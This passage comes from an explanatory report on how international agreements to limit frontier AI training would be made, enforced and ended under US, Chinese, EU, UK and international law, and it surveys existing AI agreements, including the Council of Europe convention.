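5. what Congress prefers;
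6. how formal the agreement should be;
7. how long it should last, and how urgent or routine it is;
8. what other countries usually do.

The department has published no weights for these factors, and the Congressional Research Service notes that observers think the factors leave it a great deal of discretion. For a training limit, an administration could make a reasonable case for more than one route. The limit's national importance, its effect on state AI laws and the comparison with arms control would favour a Senate treaty. The need for legislation would favour involving both houses, and urgency might favour whichever route is fastest.

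Historically, the procedure did not apply to non-binding agreements, although some agencies consulted the department anyway. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley's team that the review amounted to an exchange of emails. The department would either approve the text or suggest changing "shall" to "intend to".

### Binding abroad, enforceable at home

An agreement can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but the courts distinguish between *self-executing* provisions, which have the force of domestic law as soon as the treaty is in force, and *non-self-executing* provisions, which domestic courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to implement them. The United States is still bound internationally by non-self-executing provisions, so it may be in default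 if Congress never acts.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading case. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas, where the police had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. Mexico sued the United States over his case and about fifty others, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the convictions. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

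The Supreme Court accepted that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not enforceable law in Texas. The UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act, not as an instruction to judges. The Court also held that the President could not make the judgment enforceable by memorandum, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

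Some obligations probably can never be self-executing. Lower courts have said that a treaty alone cannot authorize public spending, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress, and have suggested the same about raising revenue and creating crimes. Mulligan notes that the Supreme Court has not ruled on this directly, but many courts and commentators agree. So even after 67 senators have approved a treaty limiting AI training, both houses of Congress will have to pass a law to make breaking the limit a crime or to have a new agency inspect data centres.

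Congress could almost certainly pass a statute regulating commercial AI training, because such training is part of interstate and foreign commerce, which Congress can regulate with or without a treaty. A treaty might slightly extend what Congress can regulate. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute protecting migratory birds because it implemented a treaty with Britain, which had acted on Canada's behalf, even if Congress could not have passed the same law without the treaty. Some scholars doubt that this reasoning extends to executive agreements.

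### Could the President limit private AI training alone?

Suppose a President signs the training limit as a sole executive agreement and then orders American developers to obtain a licence before any run above 10²⁷ operations. A developer who sued could rely on two Supreme Court decisions.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld the agreement that ended the hostage crisis in Tehran. To free the hostages, President Carter had promised to end lawsuits by Americans against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm objected, saying Iran owed it more than $3 million. The Court held that a statute on economic emergencies authorized the President to release Iran's frozen assets. It found no statute that authorized him to suspend the lawsuits, but it allowed that too, mainly because Presidents had settled such claims by executive agreement for nearly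 two centuries and Congress had accepted the practice.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could find unpaid claims. The President had agreed with Germany and other governments to handle such claims through a compensation fund and negotiation. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that California's law had to give way because it interfered with this policy, even though the agreements contained no clause overriding state law.

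A sole executive agreement can take away a private company's lawsuit and displace a state law. The President's lawyers would add that frontier AI is a matter of national security, that rival states will not wait for Congress, and that Congress has not forbidden an AI agreement. They could also borrow a newer theory from Harold Koh, Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro, under which the President needs no specific authority to make an agreement if existing law already lets him carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used a similar argument for an agreement against counterfeiting.

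The developer has the better case. The agreements in *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi* settled old claims or removed a duty that a state had imposed. Neither prohibited a business from doing something previously lawful. *Dames & Moore* also depended on a very long practice of Presidents settling claims by executive agreement, and there is no comparable practice of Presidents licensing domestic research by agreement with foreign governments. In *Medellín*, the Court described the claims-settlement power as "narrow and strictly limited" and declined to extend it.

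*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is an older case with closer facts. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because he thought a strike would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court held that he could not do so without a statute. Justice Jackson's concurrence is still the usual framework for such disputes. Under it, the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has opposed it. If a President required licences for AI training without a statute, his power to do so would be uncertain at best, and the requirement would resemble Truman's order to a domestic industry in the name of national security.

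That leaves the existing statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was at issue in *Dames & Moore*, lets the President block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It might cover a foreign customer who rents American data centres, but it is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains its own model on its own chips. Export controls apply to chips and software that leave the country. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilisation, to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which is far short of prohibiting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

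A recent ruling makes it harder to read these laws broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers Act does not authorise tariffs, although it allows the President to "regulate" imports. The ruling suggests that the present Court will not readily interpret a general phrase as granting a major power over private business, but it does not decide the AI question because the case did not involve an executive agreement.

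On balance, the President would need legislation to impose a licensing requirement on private developers. Acting alone, he could probably commit the government to using its existing powers in certain ways, such as setting export rules, attaching conditions to federal contracts or limiting what civilian agencies train. He could also sign a non-binding agreement containing the full limit, then ask Congress to pass the law.

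### The growth of non-binding agreements

Presidents have used that last option, or something like it, for more than a century. Theodore Roosevelt defended a 1905 arrangement to run the Dominican Republic's customs houses by arguing that it lasted only as long as the executive chose to continue it. In 1917 Secretary of State Robert Lansing made an agreement with Japan about China, and later told the Senate that it had no binding force and only declared the policy of the time. The idea of non-binding agreements as a distinct class became clear only in the mid-twentieth century.

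Until recently nobody knew how many non-binding agreements the United States had made, because no office collected them. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway gathered public documents, sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty agencies and sued three departments. They built two databases that together hold more than 3,000 agreements from roughly three decades. One covers joint statements and communiqués, which governments issue after meetings and usually want people to read. The other covers what the researchers call formal non-binding agreements, many of which had never been public. These often look like treaties, with numbered articles, start dates and sometimes provisions on disputes.

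They conclude that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations before their article appeared were non-binding, including the Artemis Accords on space exploration and the 2021 deal on taxing multinational companies. Binding agreements declined over the same period. Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year and Obama 148. A State Department series that also includes Senate-approved treaties lists only 62 agreements for 2022. The shift toward non-binding agreements is fairly clear, although no count of them can be complete, because the databases leave out oral understandings and exchanges of letters, and an agency can overlook its own files.

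The Senate's two-thirds rule cannot be the only reason for the shift from binding to non-binding agreements. The same study surveyed experts and officials from more than a dozen other countries and found that many of those countries had seen a similar shift, although few have anything like the American rule. Speed and flexibility attract ministries everywhere, and the officials interviewed in Washington also valued the lighter paperwork. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, Hathaway told a Council of Europe audience that governments still choose binding agreements when they want to secure an enforceable commitment, use domestic courts or send a signal.

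A non-binding agreement has no force of its own in American domestic law, but regulators or Congress can turn its terms into binding rules. Bank regulators used powers Congress had already given them to turn the non-binding Basel Accords on bank capital into rules that American banks must follow. Congress implemented the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, through the Clean Diamond Trade Act. The second example is the more useful model for AI. Governments could agree on a training limit without binding themselves, and each could then make it compulsory for developers under its own law.

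Congress used to have no right to see non-binding agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send it every executive agreement within sixty days, but the department read the Act as applying only to binding ones. Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and since 19 September 2023 the department has also had to report each month on "qualifying non-binding instruments", with the full text and a detailed description of the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them on its website, in batches at least every 120 days.

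A text qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. A declaration by the United States and China about limits on AI training would clearly meet the first test. But the duty does not cover instruments made or implemented under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. So two governments could agree on rules for military AI through their defence ministries, and Congress might have no right to the text under this law.

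Reporting informs Congress about agreements but doesn't give it a vote on them. Congress can still hold hearings, refuse money or legislate against an agreement it dislikes. In 2024, Bradley thought it was too early to judge how well the new system works, though he considered the State Department's regulations a good-faith effort. There is some reason for caution, because he and his colleagues had earlier found that even binding agreements often reached Congress late or not at all.

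### China

China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties divides agreements by importance. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements". These include political treaties, such as peace or friendship treaties; treaties on territory, extradition and judicial assistance; agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law; and any agreement that its parties have made subject to ratification. The Standing Committee decides by a majority of all its members, and the President of China then ratifies.

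The State Council, China's cabinet, approves agreements that need formal approval but are not on that list. Less important agreements need neither step, and the ministry concerned registers them or reports them to the State Council for the record. In 2022 the State Council issued more detailed Measures for the Administration of the Conclusion of Treaties, which took effect on 1 January 2023 and regulate how ministries prepare a treaty, consult one another and obtain permission to negotiate and sign.

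A binding limit on AI training would probably go to the Standing Committee, either because the parties would provide for ratification or because China would have to change its laws. The vote would be a much smaller obstacle than in Washington. The Communist Party's leadership controls both the cabinet and the legislature, so a text it has approved is unlikely to fail. The uncertainty for a foreign negotiator comes earlier, while the leadership is deciding. The 1990 law covers treaties and other documents "of the nature of a treaty or agreement", so purely political declarations do not have to go through these steps.

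### The European Union

The European Union can make treaties in its own name under the procedure in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends opening negotiations. The Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, authorises the negotiations and can give the negotiator instructions. Once a text is negotiated, the Council decides whether to sign it and later whether to conclude it, the Union's equivalent of ratification.

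The Council normally decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the Union's population, but some subjects require unanimity. The European Parliament must consent to several kinds of agreement, including those in fields where it legislates jointly with the Council. The two passed the Union's AI Act jointly, so a treaty on commercial AI would very likely need the Parliament's consent. A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the Union's founding treaties. If the court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force for the Union unless it is amended or the founding treaties are revised.

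An AI agreement could go beyond the European Union's powers, particularly if it dealt with national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state. The usual solution is a *mixed agreement*, to which the Union and its member states all become parties. Every member state then has to complete its own approval procedure, so one national parliament can delay the agreement for years.

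The European Union is stricter than the United States about who must approve non-binding agreements. In 2013 the Commission signed an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland about Swiss payments to new member states, without asking the Council to approve the final text. The Court of Justice annulled the decision to sign in *Council v Commission* (2016). It held that signing even a non-binding agreement of this kind involves a policy choice that the Council must make. A Commission official negotiating a non-binding AI declaration on the Union's behalf would therefore need to check whether the Council has approved the text, as well as whether its wording avoids binding commitments.

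### The United Kingdom

In Britain the government makes treaties, and Parliament has a limited power to object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days. If neither House votes against it in that time, the government may ratify it, even without a debate or vote.

If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can explain why the government wants to proceed, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can keep objecting, so in principle it can block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can only force the minister to give an explanation. The government can bypass the process in exceptional cases. A treaty does not change British domestic law by itself, so to bind developers the government would need an Act of Parliament, or regulations under an existing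 one.

The 2010 Act does not apply to non-binding memoranda of understanding, which ministers have used for controversial policies. In April 2022 the UK government agreed by memorandum to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and a committee of the House of Lords complained that this had avoided parliamentary scrutiny. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, the government replaced the memorandum with a binding treaty that promised stronger protections. The 2010 Act applied to the treaty. The Lords voted in January 2024 to delay ratification until the protections were working, but the Commons raised no objection, and the government ratified the treaty in April.

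## What changes in law when an agreement is binding?

A state that breaks a binding agreement becomes legally responsible to the other parties. They can demand that it stop and repair the harm, and they may withhold some of what they owe it. If the text is non-binding, they can still protest and retaliate politically, but they have no legal claim for breach. Suppose several states have adopted the training limit, and State B finds out that a developer in one of them, State A, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations without a licence.

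### The breach under the binding version

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot rely on its domestic law to justify a failure to perform, so State A could not excuse itself by saying that its parliament never passed the licensing law. In the United States, as Kirgis explains, Congress can override an earlier treaty as a matter of domestic law, but the country is then in breach towards its treaty partners. American courts therefore try hard to interpret statutes to avoid this conflict. In 1988 a federal judge in New York refused to apply a new anti-terrorism statute to the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission at the United Nations, because Congress had not made clear that it meant to override the United States' headquarters agreement with the UN.

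The International Law Commission set out the consequences of a breach in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, much of which courts treat as customary law. A company's acts are not normally the acts of its state, so State B has to argue that State A failed to ensure that nobody trained such a model. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by private contractors, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's duty to "ensure" that its contractors complied as a duty to do its utmost, without guaranteeing success in every case. On that reading, State A might not be in breach if it licensed developers and inspected data centres but missed a training run that a developer had hidden. Negotiators who want states to guarantee the result would have to say so in the treaty.

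If State A breaches the treaty, it must end the violation, continue to perform the treaty and make full reparation. The classic statement of the duty to make reparation is a 1928 judgment about a nitrate factory at Chorzów, which Poland had taken over in violation of a convention with Germany. Reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act, whether by restoring the earlier situation, paying for the damage or acknowledging the wrong. These remedies are hard to apply to an AI model. State A could order the developer to delete the model, but the developer's staff would still know what they learned from training it, and State B would find it hard to value the lead it had lost.

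State B may also take *countermeasures*, which means withholding something it legally owes State A to make State A comply. In 1978 French police stopped Pan Am passengers from leaving their aircraft in Paris, in a dispute over whether the airline could switch to a smaller plane in London. The United States prepared to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal held that it was entitled to. Countermeasures have to be proportionate, and the injured state must normally first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate. It should also choose measures that let it resume its own obligations later. State B would have trouble defending an oversized training run of its own as a countermeasure, because nobody can undo what a developer learns from one. Suspending a trade concession would be easier to justify.

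If a breach is *material*, Article 60 also allows the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. An unlicensed run at three times the threshold would probably qualify if State A had allowed it, while a late report would not. If the treaty has only two parties, the innocent one may end it. If it has more, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. That rule suits disarmament treaties, where one state's cheating removes the others' reason for restraint, and it would suit a training limit for much the same reason. States may not use the rules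 on material breach to suspend or end protections for people in humanitarian treaties, so a state cannot mistreat prisoners of war even if its enemy does.

State B can do all of this without a court, and would often have to, because an international court can hear the claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The arbitration clause in the binding version provides that acceptance in advance.

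Britain's asylum scheme with Rwanda gained an arbitration clause only when a treaty replaced the original memorandum. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) records that the treaty sent disputes first to a joint committee, then to political consultations and finally to arbitration. Rwanda claimed further payments after a new British government cancelled the scheme, and it began arbitration in November 2025 after the first two stages failed.

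Rwanda lost. The tribunal found that Rwanda had agreed in diplomatic notes of November 2024 to forgo the payments due in April 2025 and April 2026, according to Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal*. allAfrica reported that the arbitrators were divided about the 2025 payment and unanimous about the 2026 one. The treaty secured Rwanda a hearing, but an exchange of notes had been enough to waive the payments.

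### The same conduct under the non-binding version

If the states had adopted the declaration instead, State B could still protest and publish its evidence. It could stop applying the limit at once, without showing that the breach was material. It could also use *retorsion*, which is retaliation by means that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a summit. But it could not claim reparation, and it would break the law if it withheld something it owed State A under another treaty.

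The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme was non-binding, so when President Trump abandoned it in 2018 and restored American sanctions, Iran could not sue for breach of it. Iran sued instead under a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States, arguing that the sanctions violated its trade provisions. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to exempt certain humanitarian goods from the sanctions, and the Trump administration announced the same day that it would end the 1955 treaty. The Court held in 2021 that it could hear the case.

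States that make a non-binding agreement are still subject to international law. Fife reports a suggestion in the Drafting Committee that the commentary emphasise this. If State A had helped its developer steal the computing power from State B's government, the disclaimer in the declaration would not protect State A from a claim about the theft.

### Binding does not mean enforced, precise, verified or permanent

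A treaty can be binding without any means of enforcement. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but the pact provided for no court or penalty. Germany, Italy and Japan were all parties, and all three later went to war. Even a court judgment may have little effect. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

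A binding agreement can be imprecise, unverified or temporary. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", and the parties have argued for decades about what that demands of the nuclear powers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined the convention and violated it by running a very large secret weapons programme. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, set exact limits on deployed warheads and provided for on-site inspections, but its terms did not allow the parties to extend it beyond February 2026.

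A non-binding agreement may include provisions that some of these treaties lacked. The Iran deal, which was non-binding, capped the country's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms and gave international inspectors access to its facilities. Anyone who wants an AI treaty to provide for inspectors or penalties will have to negotiate for those as well as for binding force.

### Leaving a treaty

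Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set particular criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state leaving before the others, and such clauses usually require notice. Finke cites a sample of 86 agreements in which most notice periods were longer than four months.

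Under Article 56, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases, the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not withdraw unless every other party agreed.

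Article 62 lets a party end or withdraw from a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary invoked this rule to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It had stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty over in May 1992, citing the end of communism, the project's worsening economics and new knowledge about the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that these changes were not enough. It also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the river, because the diversion was too drastic to be a lawful countermeasure. But the diversion began in October 1992, five months after Hungary declared the treaty over, so Hungary could not use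 it to justify that decision. The treaty therefore stayed in force, although both sides had broken it.

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI limit if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that negotiators did not foresee, and they already foresee this one. They would do better to provide for it in an exit clause.

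Many arms-control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events to the others. States can still disagree about whether a withdrawal followed the required procedure. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. States still disagree about whether its withdrawal was valid.

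The United States has left three arms-control treaties this century. The table compares those exits with its exit from the non-binding Iran deal, because people often assume that treaties are harder to leave than non-binding agreements.

| Text | Notice required | Notice or announcement | American participation ended | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months | December 2001 | June 2002 | Need for defences against terrorists and hostile states |
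| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Six months | February 2019 | August 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the treaty's range limits |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Six months | May 2020 | November 2020 | Russian restrictions on observation flights |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 (non-binding) | None | May 2018 | May 2018 | The deal's terms, including limits that expired |

The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each required the United States to give six months' notice before withdrawing, and no other party could veto its departure. The ABM and INF treaties allowed a party to withdraw to protect its "supreme interests", but each party judged its own interests. Open Skies required a conference of the parties to discuss the effects of a withdrawal, but no statement of reasons. The United States stopped performing the INF Treaty without waiting six months, by suspending its obligations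 in February 2019, citing Russia's material breach.

A stricter exit clause can delay withdrawal by years. The Paris Agreement barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years, then required them to wait another year after giving notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Treaties with restrictive exit clauses, and many with none, are therefore harder to leave than non-binding agreements, but the usual six-month clause makes only a small difference. A state that leaves also remains responsible for any breach it committed while the treaty was in force.

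### Can the President leave a Senate treaty alone?

The Constitution describes how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Powell thought the suit was premature because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the President.

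Presidents have since ended many treaties without a vote. When 32 members of the House challenged the ABM withdrawal, a federal court dismissed their case in 2002 without deciding who was right. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from Open Skies. The Trump administration did not comply, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A December 2023 law bars the President from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

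Practice supports the President's power to withdraw from a treaty without Congress, at least when the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress has not objected. If Congress has forbidden withdrawal, the President's case is much weaker under Justice Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*. Other governments therefore have to allow for the possibility that an AI treaty approved by the Senate might last only until the next President gives notice. However, if Congress had passed a statute to license American developers, withdrawal would not by itself repeal it. Unless the statute was tied to the treaty, its limit on those developers would continue to apply as domestic law.

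### Legal effects of non-binding texts

The International Law Commission has yet to draft conclusions on the legal effects of non-binding agreements, which Forteau plans to address in his next report. Some members found it paradoxical that such agreements could have legal effects. Oyarzábal accepts that they may have indirect effects, but he opposes applying the rules on amending or ending treaties to them by analogy because that would blur the distinction between treaties and non-binding agreements.

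The least controversial legal effect of a non-binding agreement is on how treaties are interpreted. In 1983 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum about airport charges at Heathrow, a subject their 1977 air services treaty also covered. The arbitrators in a later dispute held that the memorandum created no separate obligations, but they used it to help interpret the treaty. A non-binding declaration on AI could similarly help a court decide how an older treaty on trade or weapons applies to AI models.

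Non-binding texts can also be evidence of *custom*. For a customary rule to exist, states must generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice cited American support for the Helsinki Final Act, among other texts, as evidence that the United States regarded the ban on the use of force as law. A declaration on AI would be weaker evidence of such a belief if its signatories had expressly denied any legal duty, and it could not substitute for the required practice.

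*Estoppel* is more doubtful. It bars a state from going back on a clear position if another state has relied on that position and suffered as a result. Santalova reports that the Commission's members were more cautious about estoppel than about interpretation or custom. When Bolivia argued estoppel against Chile, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its detriment. Suppose State B cancels a data centre because State A has declared that it will respect the training limit. State B has relied on the declaration to its detriment, but State A will answer that nobody could reasonably rely on a text as a legal commitment when its last sentence says it is not one.

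A non-binding text can gain legal force when a binding one incorporates it. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards, is voluntary, but under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, national rules that conform to those standards are presumed lawful. A 2015 Security Council resolution endorsed the Iran deal and provided for UN sanctions to return if a participant complained of serious non-performance. Britain, France and Germany invoked that mechanism in 2025, but Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had validly returned.

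Negotiators can also use a non-binding text as a draft for a treaty. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours. Negotiators drew on the guidelines to write a binding convention on early notification, which the agency's members adopted five months after the accident.

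## Which existing AI agreements are legally binding?

No treaty devoted to artificial intelligence was in force in November 2026. States have written one, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, but it needs five ratifications to enter into force and had one in late October. The other well-known AI agreements between states are non-binding. Two of the most prominent AI commitments come from companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty.

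Some treaties on other subjects also apply to AI. Human rights law and the laws of war apply to a state's use of AI, as they do to its use of any other tool. A few recent trade agreements also mention AI by name. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and which is in force, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI, which legally binds them only to try.

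| Text | Date | Participants | Legal force | Decisive wording | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed | Treaty | "Shall adopt or maintain"; "subject to ratification" | Not in force; one ratification of the five it needs |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU | Non-binding | The OECD Council "recommends" | In use |
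| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time | Non-binding | "On a voluntary basis" | In use |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding | "We resolve to work together" | Led to further summits |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Non-binding | Leaders "affirm" and "call for" | Led to a network of AI safety institutes |
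| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK | Non-binding | Lists shared priorities | No body monitors it |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations when published | Non-binding | Presents its initiatives as voluntary | Latest in the summit series |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | March and July 2024, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | Recommendations to states; effective inside the UN | "Encourages", "calls upon" | Scientific panel appointed February 2026 |
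| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Non-binding | "States should" | No monitoring body |
| Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | United States and China | Non-binding | Leaders "affirmed the need" | Exists only in separate official summaries |
| US-China AI dialogue | September 2026 | United States and China | Non-binding | "To exchange views" | Incident channel still being set up in November |
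| Planned instrument on autonomous weapons | Mandate of November 2026 | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Undecided | "Instrument", without "legally binding" | Two years of drafting ahead |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Not an agreement between states | "Voluntary commitments" | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Not an agreement between states | Voluntary | Signed |

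### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The organisation adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September (Council of Europe, 2024).

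Under most of its articles, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to achieve some result, such as protecting privacy or making someone accountable for harm, but can choose the measures. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who gets disability benefits. Since such a system could significantly affect human rights, the government would have to make sure that the office documents how it uses the system, that rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. The government would also need a process for identifying and reducing the system's risks, which should include testing before first use where appropriate.

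Parties must also set up independent bodies with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee domestic compliance. They must assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium, but the convention does not name any such use. A party can therefore meet this requirement without banning anything, as long as it considers the question honestly.

The duties vary in strength between provisions. A party "shall ensure" procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. It only "shall seek to ensure" that people are told when they are dealing with a machine, and it is "called upon" to provide controlled environments for testing new systems, as appropriate. The whole text is a treaty, but a government could breach the first of these provisions much more easily than the last.

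#### What it leaves out

The convention does not cover matters of national defence, such as a defence ministry's targeting software. A party may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect national security interests, such as an intelligence agency's use of a surveillance system, but the party must still respect other international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

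The third exception covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a very large, unreleased model would normally fall under this exception, so the convention would do almost nothing to enforce a training limit like the 10²⁷ example, even among its own parties. The parties must, however, exchange information about significant risks as appropriate, expressly including risks that arise in research.

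#### How it reaches companies

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

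The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations on how parties will address private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The European Union says it will do the same through its AI Act, which already binds companies operating in the Union. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to choose. Negotiators accepted this choice to keep states with very different regulatory systems in the same treaty. As a result, a company cannot learn its duties from the convention alone and has to check each country's declaration and then that country's law.

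#### Who checks, and how a party can leave

A Conference of the Parties will review how the convention is working. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Parties that disagree about what the convention requires must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so neither can force the other into court under the convention.

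Any party can leave the convention on three months' notice without giving a reason, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in Finke's sample of treaties. But the convention allows only one type of reservation, a statement by which a state excludes particular provisions when it joins. This reservation is for federal states whose central government does not control everything the convention covers. The United States could use it for matters that fall under the authority of US states.

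### Signed by 21, ratified by one

The Dutch register listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Five are other states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The last is the European Union, which on 15 May 2026 became the first to ratify. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification, and its treaty office recorded it in *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Dutch register gave no date for entry into force.

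To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is neither a state nor a member of the Council. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from Council members. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

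All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, but none is listed separately in the register because the Union joined in its own name. Unless some of them also sign, the three Council members that must ratify will have to come from outside the Union. Ratification by the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel would not be enough, because none of them is a Council member.

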